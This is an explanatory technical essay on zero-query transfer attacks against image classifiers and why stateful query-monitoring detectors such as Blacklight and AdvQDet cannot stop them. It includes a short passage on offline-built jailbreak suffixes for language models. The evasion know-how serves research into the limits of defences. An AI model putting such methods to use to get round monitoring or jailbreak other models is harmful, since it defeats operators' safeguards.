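# Zero-query transfer attacks and the limits of query-counting defences

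## Black-box attackers and defences that watch their queries

In a black-box attack, someone who can send inputs to a machine-learning model and read its outputs, but cannot look inside it, tries to make it err. Companies usually offer their models as online services, which lets them monitor every input. Several defences therefore count the inputs (queries) a user sends, or compare each query with earlier ones, and block the user when the pattern suggests that an attack is being developed. How well this works depends on how many queries the attacker needs, and some attackers need none before the one that delivers the attack.

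Most of the research concerns image classifiers, so the basic definitions come from there. A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns a label f(x) from a fixed list. To the classifier an image is a row of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, uses images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels, so each image is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, with every coordinate between 0 and 1. An adversarial example is a second input x′ that lies close to x and gets a different label:

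d(x, x′) ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ f(x)

Here d is a measure of distance and ε is the perturbation limit. Researchers choose ε small enough that the true content doesn't change (a dog with slightly altered pixels is still a dog). They mostly measure distance by either the largest change to any single coordinate, written ℓ∞, or ordinary straight-line distance, written ℓ2. Under an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, no colour value may change by more than 5% of its range, or about 13 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong label the attacker chose beforehand.

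The definition's starting point, a given x, matters. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) point out in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who would accept any error needs no technique. Their CIFAR-10 classifier is 92% accurate, so trying about 13 ordinary images should produce an error. They are concerned with an attacker who wants one specific image misclassified.

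### What the attacker can observe

In the white-box setting the attacker holds the model's weights, the numbers that training has fixed, and can therefore compute a gradient. A loss function ℓ scores how wrong the model's output is, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels gives the direction in which a small change to the image makes the output wrong fastest. The attacker starts with an alteration δ of zero and repeats

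δ ← δ + η ∇ₓ ℓ(f(x + δ), y)

where y is the correct label and η the step size, trimming δ whenever it grows past ε. Training does the same thing in reverse, moving the weights downhill where the attack moves the pixels uphill. All of this happens on the attacker's own computer, and the operator of the model has no opportunity to notice it.

A black-box attacker cannot see the model's weights, so it cannot compute the gradient and must work from the service's output. Some services return a list of probabilities F(x), one score for each class, of which f(x) is the largest entry. These scores are often called soft labels. Other services return only the label, known as the hard label. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) calls attacks on the first kind of service score-based and attacks on the second decision-based. Scores help an attacker much more, because a tiny change in the image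 changes them slightly even when the label stays the same. An operator can weaken score-based attacks by truncating the scores or adding noise to them (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026, *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*). Chen and colleagues consider the label-only service realistic and design their defence for it. They also report some evidence that a service returning scores would be harder to defend.

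A query-based attack builds an adversarial example from the target model's answers to many queries. A zero-query attack builds it offline, typically on a surrogate model that the attacker has full access to, and then submits only the finished example, so it does not leave a series of queries for a defence to detect.

### Why query-based attacks repeat themselves

The trail exists because a query-based attack has to measure what a white-box attack can calculate. Suppose the service returns scores, and write L(x) for the loss that the attacker works out from them. The attacker nudges the image by a small amount σ in a random direction u and compares the two results:

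[L(x + σu) − L(x)] / σ ≈ u · ∇L(x)

Each comparison gives the slope along only one of many possible directions in a 3,072-dimensional space. The attacker therefore averages over many random directions, takes a short step along the estimated gradient, and repeats the process from the new point. The approximation holds only while σ is small, so the queries for each estimate have to be close to a single point. Queries farther away would measure the slope of a different part of the function.

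Label-only services make the crowding worse. Almost every probe near x returns the same label, so an attacker can't estimate a gradient directly from the labels. The label-only version of NES (natural evolution strategies, a well-known gradient-estimation attack) instead starts from an image with the target label and works back towards the original image. The attack queries a tighter cluster of points around each probe and uses the fraction with the target label in place of the missing score. If a gradient estimate needs n probes and each probe needs s labels, one step takes n × s queries, nearly all of them near-copies of one another.

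The Boundary Attack uses no gradients. It too starts from an image with the wanted label, then alternates a random step along the decision boundary (the surface where the classifier switches from one label to another) with a small step towards the original picture, so each query is close to the last. A later attack, HopSkipJump, combines the two ideas by finding the boundary with binary search and estimating a gradient there. Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025) found in *Mind the Gap* that HopSkipJump uses about 96% of its queries for the gradient estimates and only 4% for the search.

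Li and colleagues say a typical attack takes between a thousand and a million queries, and they treat the similarity among those queries as an invariant. Whichever image an attack starts from, it has to finish within ε of the original image, and it gets there by refining earlier attempts. Ordinary users seldom send images so similar to one another.

The differences between successive attack queries also follow a recognisable pattern. Suppose an attack sends three probes around the same point, x + u₁, x + u₂ and x + u₃, where the u's are random vectors of equal length. The changes between queries are u₂ − u₁ and u₃ − u₂. Random vectors in thousands of dimensions are very nearly perpendicular, so the dot product of the two changes is about −|u₂|², and each change has a length of about √2·|u₂|. The cosine of the angle between them is therefore about −1/2. Park and colleagues measured this cosine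 for HopSkipJump and found it concentrated at −0.5, with further peaks at +1 and −1, the values that a search back and forth along a straight line would produce. For harmless queries, the cosine varied widely.

### Capping the number of queries

The simplest defence based on monitoring queries is a query budget, which caps the number each account may send. With a cap of B, an attack that needs N queries requires N/B accounts, rounded up. B is hard to choose. Chen and colleagues needed on average about 14,700 queries for a successful Boundary Attack on their CIFAR-10 classifier. In 2019 Google's Cloud Vision service, which labels images for paying customers, allowed each user 1,800 queries a minute and charged $1.50 per thousand. At that rate and price, the attack would take a little over eight minutes and cost about $22. A lifetime cap low enough to stop it from finishing on one account would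 also shut out an honest customer after about eight minutes of heavy use.

A query cap applies equally to a thousand holiday photographs and a thousand versions of one photograph. A stateful defence tries to tell these cases apart by storing past queries and comparing each new one with them.

### The 2019 detector

Chen and colleagues proposed the first such defence against adversarial examples. It monitors the queries sent to an existing classifier and leaves the classifier unchanged.

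Every incoming image first goes through an encoder, a small neural network that turns it into a list of 256 numbers. Comparing raw pixels would be easier, but shifting or rotating a picture slightly produces a large pixel distance between two images that look the same to a person, and an attacker could hide behind such changes. It would also oblige the operator to keep full copies of customers' pictures. The encoder therefore learns from pairs of images. In one pair, eᵢ and eₚ are the encodings of a picture and an altered version of it; in the other, eⱼ and eₙ are the encodings of two unrelated pictures. Training minimises

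‖eᵢ − eₚ‖² + max(0, m² − ‖eⱼ − eₙ‖²)

The first term pulls similar pictures together. The second pushes unrelated pictures apart until the distance between them is at least a margin m, at which point the term is zero.

The monitor stores the encodings of each user's past queries for a limited time or up to a limited number. When a new query arrives, the monitor computes the mean distance from its encoding to the 50 nearest stored encodings, regardless of when they arrived. If the mean falls below a threshold, the monitor flags the query as part of an attack and empties that user's store. The operator then closes the account, either immediately or after a random number of further queries so that the attacker cannot tell which query was flagged.

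This procedure depends on a distance threshold and the number of neighbours compared. Chen and colleagues set the threshold at the distance that would flag 0.1% of the training images if the entire set were submitted in random order. This share of harmless queries flagged is the false-positive rate, φ. Comparing more neighbours allows a larger distance threshold at the same φ, which constrains the attacker more, but the gain levels off at around 50. It also delays the first alarm, since the monitor cannot flag anything until it has 50 stored queries to compare. An attacker who builds an input elsewhere and submits it once does not reach that number.

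A false-alarm rate φ of 0.1% is high when the penalty is a closed account. If false alarms were independent, a customer who sent 1,000 varied images would have a 63% chance of triggering at least one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a deployed service might need a lower rate.

They ran both attacks, unmodified, against the protected classifier. Each attack had to produce a randomly chosen wrong label within an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05. NES took about 325,200 queries on average and triggered 6,377 detections, while the Boundary Attack took about 14,700 and triggered 288. NES needed more than twenty times as many queries because it estimates a gradient by sampling scores, and it has to estimate each of those scores by sampling labels.

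Both attacks triggered an average of one alarm per 51 queries, the highest rate possible with this detector. It needs 50 stored queries before it can raise an alarm on the next one, and it empties the store after each alarm. Both attacks therefore looked suspicious almost all the time. This limit also explains why the detector flagged fewer than 2% of the queries in an attack, which Li and colleagues later criticised, since one in 51 is 1.96%.

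Yet both attacks succeeded every time. An attacker who opens a new account after each alarm can still produce an adversarial example, but needs 288 accounts for one Boundary Attack and 6,377 for one run of NES. Chen and colleagues assume that each account requires something of real value, such as a valid credit card or phone number. If so, the defence is a serious nuisance to attackers, but it hinders them little if accounts are nearly free. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the cost of switching accounts is negligible.

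An attacker could also stay within one account by waiting. Suppose the monitor stores queries for 100 hours and the attacker somehow knows when the next query would raise an alarm. The attacker can then pause until the store empties. The most effective attack that Chen and colleagues tried set off 97 alarms per success, so avoiding every alarm this way would take over a year for each success. Even if a user sent queries at Google's maximum rate for the full 100 hours, the operator would need to store only 5.5 gigabytes, at about 14 cents a month in 2019 prices.

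### What later detectors compare

Later designs keep the same structure. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) divides it into a feature extractor, a store of past queries, a similarity measure and an action to take on a match. The designs differ mainly in what they compare.

- Blacklight, by Li and colleagues, cuts each image into segments, hashes them into a fingerprint, and looks for overlap with the fingerprints of all users' queries.
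- PIHA, from 2023, compares perceptual hashes, short codes designed to stay the same under small changes of pixels and colour.
- AdvQDet, by Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *AdvQDet*, compares encodings from a specially tuned version of CLIP, a large pretrained image model.
- QPA, by Li, Zhang and colleagues, links each query to its most similar predecessors in a graph and judges the shape of the graph.
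- GWAD, by Park and colleagues, compares the changes between successive queries, using the cosine described above.
- The newest design, which Lee and colleagues published in June 2026, looks for similar queries and then checks whether the model's scores on them depend on one another over time, as they would if each query grew out of the last answer.

Blacklight keeps one store of past queries for all accounts, a design that PIHA and AdvQDet also adopted, so an attacker can't clear their query history by opening a new account. Blacklight and PIHA also reject the matching query instead of closing the account, while AdvQDet can repeat the answer it gave to the earlier similar query, so that the attacker learns nothing new. In their original tests, Li and colleagues found that Blacklight caught most attacks within the first two to six queries and that rejecting every flagged query reduced the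 attacks' success rate to zero.

Such results have not lasted, because adaptive query attacks, designed with the defence in mind, have repeatedly weakened these detectors. The most recent example is a 2026 evaluation by Ali, Azad and colleagues, *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*.

The obvious response is to flag queries that are less alike, but this risks flagging more harmless users. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues treat this trade-off as fundamental to stateful defences in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. Some honest traffic is naturally repetitive. Lee and colleagues give the example of a surveillance camera, whose successive frames are almost identical, and they include a second check largely to clear such cases.

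Road signs are even harder, since signs with different meanings can look very similar. Ali and colleagues tested AdvQDet on German road signs and counted how often a harmless image triggered an alarm by matching a sign of a different class. At a similarity threshold of 0.90, this happened for 16% of stop signs and 99.5% of 80 km/h speed limit signs. Raising the threshold to 0.95, so that only closer matches counted, reduced the rate to 0.5% for stop signs but only to 73% for 80 km/h signs.

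## What counts as a zero-query attack and how its success is measured

The "zero" in "zero-query attack" refers to the number of answers from the target model used to build the input. The attacker still has to submit the finished input, and that submission is a query like any other.

Write S for the surrogate model (or a group of surrogates attacked together), A for the attack algorithm and r for any random choices it makes. A zero-query attacker computes

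x′ = A(S, x, y, r)

and then submits x′. The target f does not appear on the right-hand side. To settle a doubtful case, imagine that the operator had switched the target off while the attacker was working. If the attacker would have produced exactly the same x′, the attack is zero-query.

Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) make the same distinction in *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers. They define query access as the ability to query the target before sending the final input. Their example of an attacker without it is someone who writes malware to evade a victim's malware classifier but cannot test it on that classifier first. Such situations seem to be common. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) surveyed practitioners and found that 25.1% gave no access to data, queries, model or outputs. This was the second-largest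 group, after the 32.8% who gave access to test queries and the model's outputs.

### What the attacker has instead of answers

An attacker who learns nothing from the target must get information elsewhere, usually from a public model. *PUBDEF* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) sets out a threat model for this case, which specifies what the attacker can and cannot do. The attacker can download and inspect every public model trained for the target's task. They cannot train or fine-tune a network, either because no suitable training data is public or because the effort would outweigh the benefit of the attack. They may submit "one or more" finished inputs to the target but cannot run a query-based attack.

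Sitawarin and colleagues chose that last restriction partly because operators already have other defences against query-based attacks. It also suits tasks such as authentication and malware detection, where a failed attempt exposes the attacker immediately. The restriction leaves the attacker a finite set of options, each pairing a public model with a known attack algorithm. Their experiments covered all 264 combinations of 24 public models and 11 algorithms.

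In the "no-box" setting, the attacker has no public models either. *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* (Li, Guo and Chen, 2020) describes an attacker who cannot query the target and has neither its training data nor any model pretrained on that data. The attacker can only collect a few pictures of the same general kind, at most 20 from two classes.

A classifier trained on 20 pictures memorises them and learns little that carries over to other models. Li, Guo and Chen had most success with an auto-encoder, a network that compresses an image and then builds an image from the compressed version. They trained it to output one chosen picture from the first class for every picture in that class, and one from the second class for every picture in that one, so it could succeed only by learning to tell the classes apart. They trained a new surrogate for each image they attacked. On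 a commercial celebrity-recognition service run by Clarifai, attacks using ten face pictures each cut average accuracy from 100% to 15.4%, about as much as an attack built on a pretrained face-recognition model. Their experiments allowed perturbations of up to 0.1, and this limit makes attacks easier than the one Chen and colleagues used to test their detector, which was half as large. Li, Guo and Chen conclude that secrecy about the model and its data, combined with a limit on queries, is no longer adequate.

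Other researchers use the same label for different attackers. *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) keeps the strict version and explains that the attacker's sample must be small because an attacker with as many pictures as the target's training set could train a near copy of the target. Withholding the training data would then be pointless. *Adversarial Example Games* (2020) also forbids queries, but gives its "NoBox" attacker a dataset similar to the target's training data and knowledge of the type of model. Success rates for one of these attackers may therefore be a poor guide to success rates for the other.

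Suya and colleagues classify attacks by how much the surrogate's training data overlaps with the target's. They count a pretrained surrogate's training data as part of the attacker's resources, even when the attacker has no access to it. The most studied setting assumes complete overlap, typically with both models trained on the same public image collection. Removing the overlap can reduce success considerably, so a company that trains on unusual private data should expect attacks to transfer less often than in most published results.

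### Borderline cases

An attack is not zero-query if the attacker sends the target thousands of ordinary pictures, trains a surrogate on the labels that come back, builds x′ on that surrogate and submits it once, because x′ depends on the target's earlier answers. Suya and colleagues class this as a hybrid attack. Yet the earlier queries need not resemble x′ or one another, so a similarity detector has little more to find than if the attacker had sent none. Mu, He and colleagues (2024) found in *Stealthy Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Benign Data Mirroring* that fitting a surrogate to the answers chatbots of that time gave to harmless requests can raise transfer, so attacks that send no suspicious queries are a wider class than attacks that send no queries. Sitawarin and colleagues exclude such an attacker from their threat model, though they concede that a determined and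 well-financed one could probably train a private surrogate and get past a defence designed around public models.

However, if the attacker uses an open model that somebody else trained on the target's outputs, the attack counts as zero-query for judging a defence that monitors the attacker's queries. The target's answers influence x′, but the attacker requested none of them and would have produced the same input with the target switched off.

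Now suppose the attacker builds ten versions of one image on ten surrogates and submits them in turn until one works. Each version was finished before the first submission, and the answers only tell the attacker when to stop. This is a series of zero-query attempts, of which only the first counts towards the transfer rate. The later attempts are easier to detect, because every version lies within ε of the original and so any two of them must lie close together:

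d(x′₁, x′₂) ≤ d(x′₁, x) + d(x, x′₂) ≤ 2ε

If the attacker then uses the answers to choose a surrogate for the next image, the attack becomes hybrid, because those answers helped construct that image.

Jailbreak suffixes complicate the count in another way. An attacker can build one suffix offline and attach it to a hundred different requests, each of which is a zero-query submission. Because the messages all end in the same string, a defence that compares parts of messages could link them, while one that compares whole messages might miss the connection. The hundred results also depend on one another, so thirty successes with a single suffix are weaker evidence about how often suffixes transfer than thirty successes from a hundred separately built ones.

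Finally, an attacker may test a finished input before using it for real somewhere else. If the attacker would use it regardless of the result, the test changes nothing. If the attacker rebuilds the input after a failure, the new version is no longer zero-query. If the attacker discards the failures and uses only the inputs that passed, nearly every real use succeeds, but the transfer rate doesn't rise because the test was each input's first submission.

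The table compares what these attacks leave in the operator's log. It follows from the definitions rather than from logs of real attacks.

| Attack | Queries in the log | Similarity between them | Visible oddity of content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query-based attack on one image | Usually thousands | Very high | Some intermediate images may look noisy |
| One image built offline and sent once | 1 | Nothing to compare | Slight if ε is small |
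| Up to k offline versions of one image | 1 to k | High, at most 2ε apart | Slight if ε is small |
| Surrogate trained on the target's answers, then one image | The training queries plus 1 | Can be as low as in ordinary traffic | Slight |
| One suffix on m requests | m | Low overall, but with an identical ending | High if the suffix is unreadable |
| One check, then one real use of the same model | 2 | Identical | Same as for a single submission |

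Even a single altered image may match an earlier query if another customer has already submitted the original and the operator keeps one store for all accounts, as Blacklight does. An attacker can avoid this by starting from a photograph that nobody else has.

### The transfer rate

The transfer rate τ is the share of inputs built on a surrogate that achieve the attacker's goal on the target at the first submission. For n inputs,

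τ = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[goalᵢ reached by f(x′ᵢ)]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The goal is f(x′ᵢ) ≠ yᵢ for an untargeted attack and f(x′ᵢ) = tᵢ for a targeted one, with tᵢ the chosen label. For a jailbreak suffix the goal is an answer to a request that the model would otherwise refuse, so a person or a program has to judge each reply.

The attacker's goal can greatly change the result. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built adversarial examples from 500 images on a standard classifier and tested them on three others. With an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255, the strongest of their seven attacks had an average τ of 71.9% when any wrong label counted as success and 11.7% when the attack had to produce a chosen one. Reducing the limit to 4/255 lowered these figures to 14.3% and 0.3%. The attack fooled its surrogate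 at least 95% of the time in all four tests, so a failure to find adversarial examples cannot explain the lower figures.

Wang and colleagues suspect that many untargeted attacks succeed at 16/255 because they damage the image enough to confuse any classifier, and they recommend the smaller limit for studying transfer. The smaller limit suits research into why models share weaknesses. The cause matters less to an operator, because a misclassified image does the same harm either way, provided people can still recognise what it shows. In tasks with only two labels, there is no difference between targeted and untargeted attacks. A deepfake detector, for example, labels images "authentic" or "manipulated", so an attacker who wants a manipulated picture to pass as authentic has only one wrong label to aim for.

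The target's ordinary errors can inflate τ as well. Let a be the target's accuracy on unaltered inputs, τ_c the transfer rate among the inputs it first got right, and w the share of its existing errors that remain errors after the attack. Then

share wrong after the attack = a·τ_c + (1 − a)·w

If a classifier is 92% accurate, an attack with a τ_c of 10% that leaves all the old errors in place produces an error rate of 9.2% + 8% = 17.2%. An attack that does nothing produces an error rate of 8%. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports the target's accuracy on transferred images, drawn from a standard test collection, which combines errors caused by the attack with errors the classifier already made. Li, Guo and Chen also use accuracy, but the Clarifai service started at 100%, so its fall to 15.4% corresponds to a τ of 84.6%.

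Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, count only the images that the target got right before the attack. Wang and colleagues keep only images that every system in the comparison got right. This tests all targets on the same images, but it probably favours easy ones, which may be harder to attack successfully.

Another option is to count only the inputs that fooled the surrogate. The attacker can identify these without querying the target, so the attack is still zero-query. This rate suits an attacker who needs any ten of a thousand manipulated images to get through, because they can discard the ones that failed to fool the surrogate. An attacker who needs a particular image to get through cannot discard any, and should count every input.

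*The Effect of Class Definitions on the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) divides the success rate on the target by the success rate on the surrogate, which differs from this conditional rate. Suppose that 60 of 100 images fool the surrogate, that 30 fool the target, and that 10 of those 30 had failed on the surrogate. The ratio is 30/60, or 50%, but only 20 of the 60 surrogate successes transferred, or 33%. The ratio can exceed 1 if the target is the weaker model, so it can't be read as a probability. When Wang and colleagues compare robust targets, they divide τ by the success rate of a white-box attack on the same target. This shows how much of the achievable damage transfers, and it can be high even when τ is low.

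### Choosing among surrogates

When an attacker uses several surrogates, successes can also be counted for each surrogate separately or for all of them together. In an example with ten inputs and two surrogates, A and B, the images built on A fool the target for inputs 1 to 4, and those built on B fool it for inputs 3 to 7. A therefore succeeds on four inputs, B on five, and the two together on seven, since both succeed on inputs 3 and 4. In the same example, the target misclassifies input 3 even before any attack. B's images fool B itself on eight inputs, including the five that fool the target, but only one of those five produces the label the attacker wants.

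| What is counted | Transfer rate |
|---|---|
| A alone | 4/10 = 40% |
| B alone, the best single surrogate | 5/10 = 50% |
| Average of A and B | 45% |
| Success by either surrogate | 7/10 = 70% |
| B, without the input the target already got wrong | 4/9 = 44% |
| B, among inputs that fooled B | 5/8 = 63% |
| B, with the chosen wrong label | 1/10 = 10% |

All seven figures describe the same experiment. An attacker who picks a surrogate at random can expect a 45% success rate, and one who knows that B is better can expect 50%. To reach 70% with one submission per image, the attacker would have to know which surrogate suits which image. Without that knowledge, the attacker can reach 70% by sending B's ten images first and then A's versions of the five that failed. That takes 15 submissions, and the last five are near-copies of earlier ones.

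Mamede and colleagues show how large the gap becomes with a bigger pool. They trained 60 deepfake detectors and used each in turn as the target, with the other 59 as surrogates. They perturbed 2,000 manipulated images within an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, using AutoAttack (a standard combination of attacks) and a method that optimises the image to keep working after small rotations, shifts and added noise. Averaged over surrogates, τ was 7.21% for AutoAttack and 19.52% for the other method. When they counted an image as a success if any surrogate, with either method, produced a version that fooled the target, the rate was 96.37%. It was still 64.48% after they excluded surrogates that shared the target's exact architecture or whose training data contained all the manipulated images the target was trained on.

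They describe the two high figures as upper bounds, not as what an attacker should expect without feedback from the target. Reaching 96.37% could take as many as 118 submissions for a single image (59 surrogates times two methods), all within 16/255 of one another. Stateful defences are designed to catch such similar submissions. For an operator who relies on one, the averages are closer to the risk from a single blind submission, and the high figures show what an attacker could gain by getting around the detector.

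Reporting the best single surrogate falls between these extremes. Sitawarin and colleagues use the most successful of their 264 combinations for all images. They call this realistic because an attacker can identify a good surrogate with a limited number of queries, but an attacker who does so has used the target's answers. Choosing a good surrogate without those answers is difficult. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their resistance to white-box attack and compared the ranking with how well attacks built on each model transferred. The correlations ranged from −0.5 to 0.5 depending on the attack, so the ranking is not a reliable guide for choosing a surrogate.

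The any-surrogate success rate also depends on which surrogates are in the pool, because adding one can raise the rate but never lower it. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) acknowledges that nobody can test every possible surrogate and proposes a mixed pool, in which some models represent images much as the target does and others represent them very differently. This broadens the test, but the result still applies only to the chosen pool.

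### Pitfalls in comparing attacks

Even with an agreed formula for τ, comparisons between attacks can be misleading. Suya and colleagues found that researchers had compared new attacks with older ones that used less information. In one case, the new attack used four surrogates and needed 1,242 queries on average, while the older attack used none and needed 2,317. When they gave the older attack the same surrogates, its average fell to 117.

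Easy tests also hide differences between attacks, because almost every untargeted attack succeeds nearly 100% of the time against ordinary models with a generous perturbation limit of 16/255. Halving the limit to 8/255 could reduce success to below 60%. Against a model trained on adversarial examples to make it more robust, the success rates of the best and worst attacks differed by as much as 30 percentage points.

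An attack's measured success also depends on how long it runs. Researchers usually allow every method the same number of steps, typically 10 for untargeted attacks, and Suya and colleagues used 40 as the conventional number for targeted ones. But an attacker working offline has no reason to stop there. When they ran one targeted attack, MIDI-FGSM, for long enough, its success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80%. It also did slightly worse than a rival given the same number of steps but better given the same running time, because each of its steps took about half as long. They recommend running attacks until success levels off and comparing them by computing time.

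A zero-query attacker cannot see when success on the target levels off. Stopping once the image fools the surrogate is too early, because success on the surrogate reached 100% almost immediately, while success on the target kept rising long afterwards. The surrogate's loss is not a reliable guide either. Against one robust model, success on the target peaked after about ten steps, but the loss on the surrogate kept increasing until the end of the run. Suya and colleagues know of no local measure that reliably marks the best stopping point. A researcher who plots success on the target and reports the peak has therefore used the target's outputs to choose the input, and a real zero-query attacker should expect to do somewhat worse.

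## How the transfer rate limits the protection of query counting

Researchers who work on stateful defences acknowledge that these defences do not cover zero-query attacks. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2019 that monitoring the sequence of queries "by definition can not detect zero-query attacks". They proposed combining their detector with a second defence that makes the classifier harder to fool with transferred images. They needed both because a defence against transfer does little against an attacker who queries. Feng and colleagues, who tested existing stateful defences in a 2023 study, left out transfer attacks as "an orthogonal problem" that other defences address.

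The two problems need different defences, but the attacker can choose which kind of attack to use. An operator who relies on a detector therefore needs to know how much of the total risk it can remove, which is limited by the transfer rate τ.

### The bound

The argument has four premises:

1. The defence judges a query only by its relation to earlier queries.
2. If a first submission is unrelated to anything in the store, the defence flags it at a rate of at most φ, the rate for harmless queries.
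3. The attacker's inputs transfer at rate τ.
4. One success is enough to do the harm.

It follows that the attacker succeeds with a probability of at least τ − φ under any query budget that allows one query. This is a short derivation from the definitions, not a theorem quoted from a paper. Let T be the event that the finished input would achieve the attacker's goal on the unprotected model, and F the event that the defence flags it. The attack succeeds when T happens and F does not:

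P(T and not F) = P(T) − P(T and F) ≥ P(T) − P(F) ≥ τ − φ

The first inequality holds because T and F cannot happen together more often than F happens. The worst case for the attacker is that the defence flags only inputs that would have worked. If flags are independent of whether the input works, the success rate is τ(1 − φ). The success rate cannot exceed τ if the defence rejects what it flags.

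With two real detectors, a first submission succeeds at a rate within one percentage point of τ. The 2019 detector needs 50 stored queries before it can flag anything, so it never flags the first query from a new account, and the attacker's success rate is exactly τ. For Blacklight, Feng and colleagues report a φ of 0.2% on about a million small images, which rose to 0.9% when they loosened the similarity threshold.

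The same inequality implies that an operator must flag at least x% of harmless queries to push first-submission success x percentage points below τ. Reducing a success rate of 63.6% to 50% would require flagging at least 13.6% of harmless queries, or 21.4% if queries are flagged at random.

An attacker who can use both query-based and transfer attacks will succeed at least as often as the better method does alone. Once a detector has pushed the success rate of query-based attacks below the transfer rate τ, improving the detector further gives no added protection against this attacker.

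Chen and colleagues measured transfer on their own unprotected CIFAR-10 classifier. They trained the surrogate on the same data with the same settings to give the attacker every advantage. Two untargeted attacks produced errors on 73.8% and 59.1% of images, though these figures probably include some of the classifier's ordinary errors (it misclassifies 7.8% of unaltered images). A targeted attack succeeded on 18.8%. With the detector in place, the Boundary Attack needs 288 accounts to produce one chosen wrong label. An attacker who builds the image offline has nearly a one-in-five chance of getting the chosen label with one query from one account, without triggering the detector.

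### Two cases with opposite results

The protection a query counter can provide depends on the gap between τ and the success rate of an attacker who is allowed to keep querying. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (Suya, Chi and colleagues, 2019) measured both rates in the same experiments. Each attack first submitted an image built on surrogates, then queried the target further if that image failed. The attacks aimed for the label to which the target assigned the lowest probability, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05.

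A perfect query counter would stop every attacker after one query without affecting honest users. On CIFAR-10, the transfer rate τ was 63.6%, and further queries with the AutoZOOM attack raised success to 98.2%. The perfect counter would prevent only that increase of 34.6 percentage points, so nearly two thirds of the attacks would still work. With NES instead of AutoZOOM, success reached 99.8%, an increase of 36.2 points.

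On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, τ was only 3.4%, while NES went on to succeed on every image. The perfect counter would therefore cut the attack's success rate by 96.6 points, from 100% to 3.4%. An operator could reasonably call that strong protection, but the counter itself is no different. It removes more here because transferred images fool this classifier less often.

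The ImageNet figure offers limited reassurance because it comes from 100 images, which means three or four successes in an average run. The attacker also had to produce the least likely of 1,000 labels, which is about the hardest goal an attacker could set. A counter that protects almost completely against that attack may do little against an attacker who will accept any wrong label. Targeted attacks have since improved. In the experiments for the 2023 survey *SoK*, a longer run raised one attack's transfer rate from under 20% to nearly 80%. The set-ups differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but at a τ of 80% a counter could remove at most 20 percentage points from the attacker's success rate.

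The attacker can also raise τ by doing more work offline, which a query limit does not restrict. On ImageNet, the best single surrogate that Suya and colleagues tried in 2019 gave a targeted transfer rate of 0.2%. Attacking three surrogates at once gave the 3.4%. Three separate submissions at 0.2% each could have succeeded on at most 0.6% of images, so combining the models offline raised the success rate far more than two extra queries could have.

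### More than one try

Most budgets allow more than one query. Suppose the attacker builds k versions of an image offline, each with transfer rate τ, and submits them in turn. Let Tᵢ be the event that version i would work, and Sₖ the probability that at least one of them does. Then, leaving flags aside,

τ ≤ Sₖ ≤ min(1, kτ)

The lower limit is what the first version achieves alone. The upper limit comes from adding the k probabilities, which counts an image more than once if several of its versions work. If the tries were independent, the probability would be

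Sₖ = 1 − (1 − τ)ᵏ

Tries on the same image are not independent overall, because some images are easier to attack than others. Let p be the chance that a version of a given image works, and suppose that p differs between images but that the tries on any one image are independent given its p. Sₖ is then the average of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ over all images. This expression is concave in p, so its average is never higher than its value at the average p, which is τ. The independence formula, 1 − (1 − τ)ᵏ, therefore overstates the value of extra tries. In the extreme case, 3.4% of images transfer every time and the others never do, so Sₖ stays at 3.4% however many tries the attacker makes.

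Mamede and colleagues attacked deepfake detectors with two methods, whose transfer rates averaged 7.21% and 19.52% over 59 surrogates each. With these averages, the independence formula predicts that all 118 versions would fail for about 3 images in 100 million. They actually all failed for 3.6% of images, because some images and some targets resist nearly every attack. An attacker could do better than the formula predicts by choosing surrogates that succeed on different images, but identifying those surrogates normally requires answers from the target.

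The maximum k depends on how soon the detector reacts to near-copies. The 2019 detector allows 50 queries and can flag the 51st. Ali and colleagues cite a reported detection time of 3 queries for AdvQDet, and in their own run against an adaptive attack, the first three queries went undetected. They give QPA's average detection time as 17.8 queries against the Square Attack, which alters random square patches of the image. The table applies the formulas to the two transfer rates from 2019.

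| Defence | Undetected tries (k) | Possible success, τ = 3.4% | If independent, τ = 3.4% | Possible success, τ = 63.6% | If independent, τ = 63.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect one-query counter | 1 | 3.4% | 3.4% | 63.6% | 63.6% |
| AdvQDet | about 3 | 3.4–10.2% | 9.9% | 63.6–100% | 95.2% |
| QPA | about 17 | 3.4–57.8% | 44.5% | 63.6–100% | nearly 100% |
| 2019 detector, one account | 50 | 3.4–100% | 82.3% | 63.6–100% | nearly 100% |

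Fast detection therefore helps a lot when τ is low. AdvQDet would limit the attacker's success rate to about 10% at most, while the 2019 detector guarantees nothing beyond the first query. When τ is high, the attacker may succeed on nearly every image within three tries.

The values of k are only estimates for transfer attacks, because they come from query-based attacks. The points that the label-only NES attack samples around a single probe differ by at most 0.002 in any coordinate. Two offline versions of an image with a perturbation limit of 0.05 can differ by up to 0.1, so a detector might take longer to connect them.

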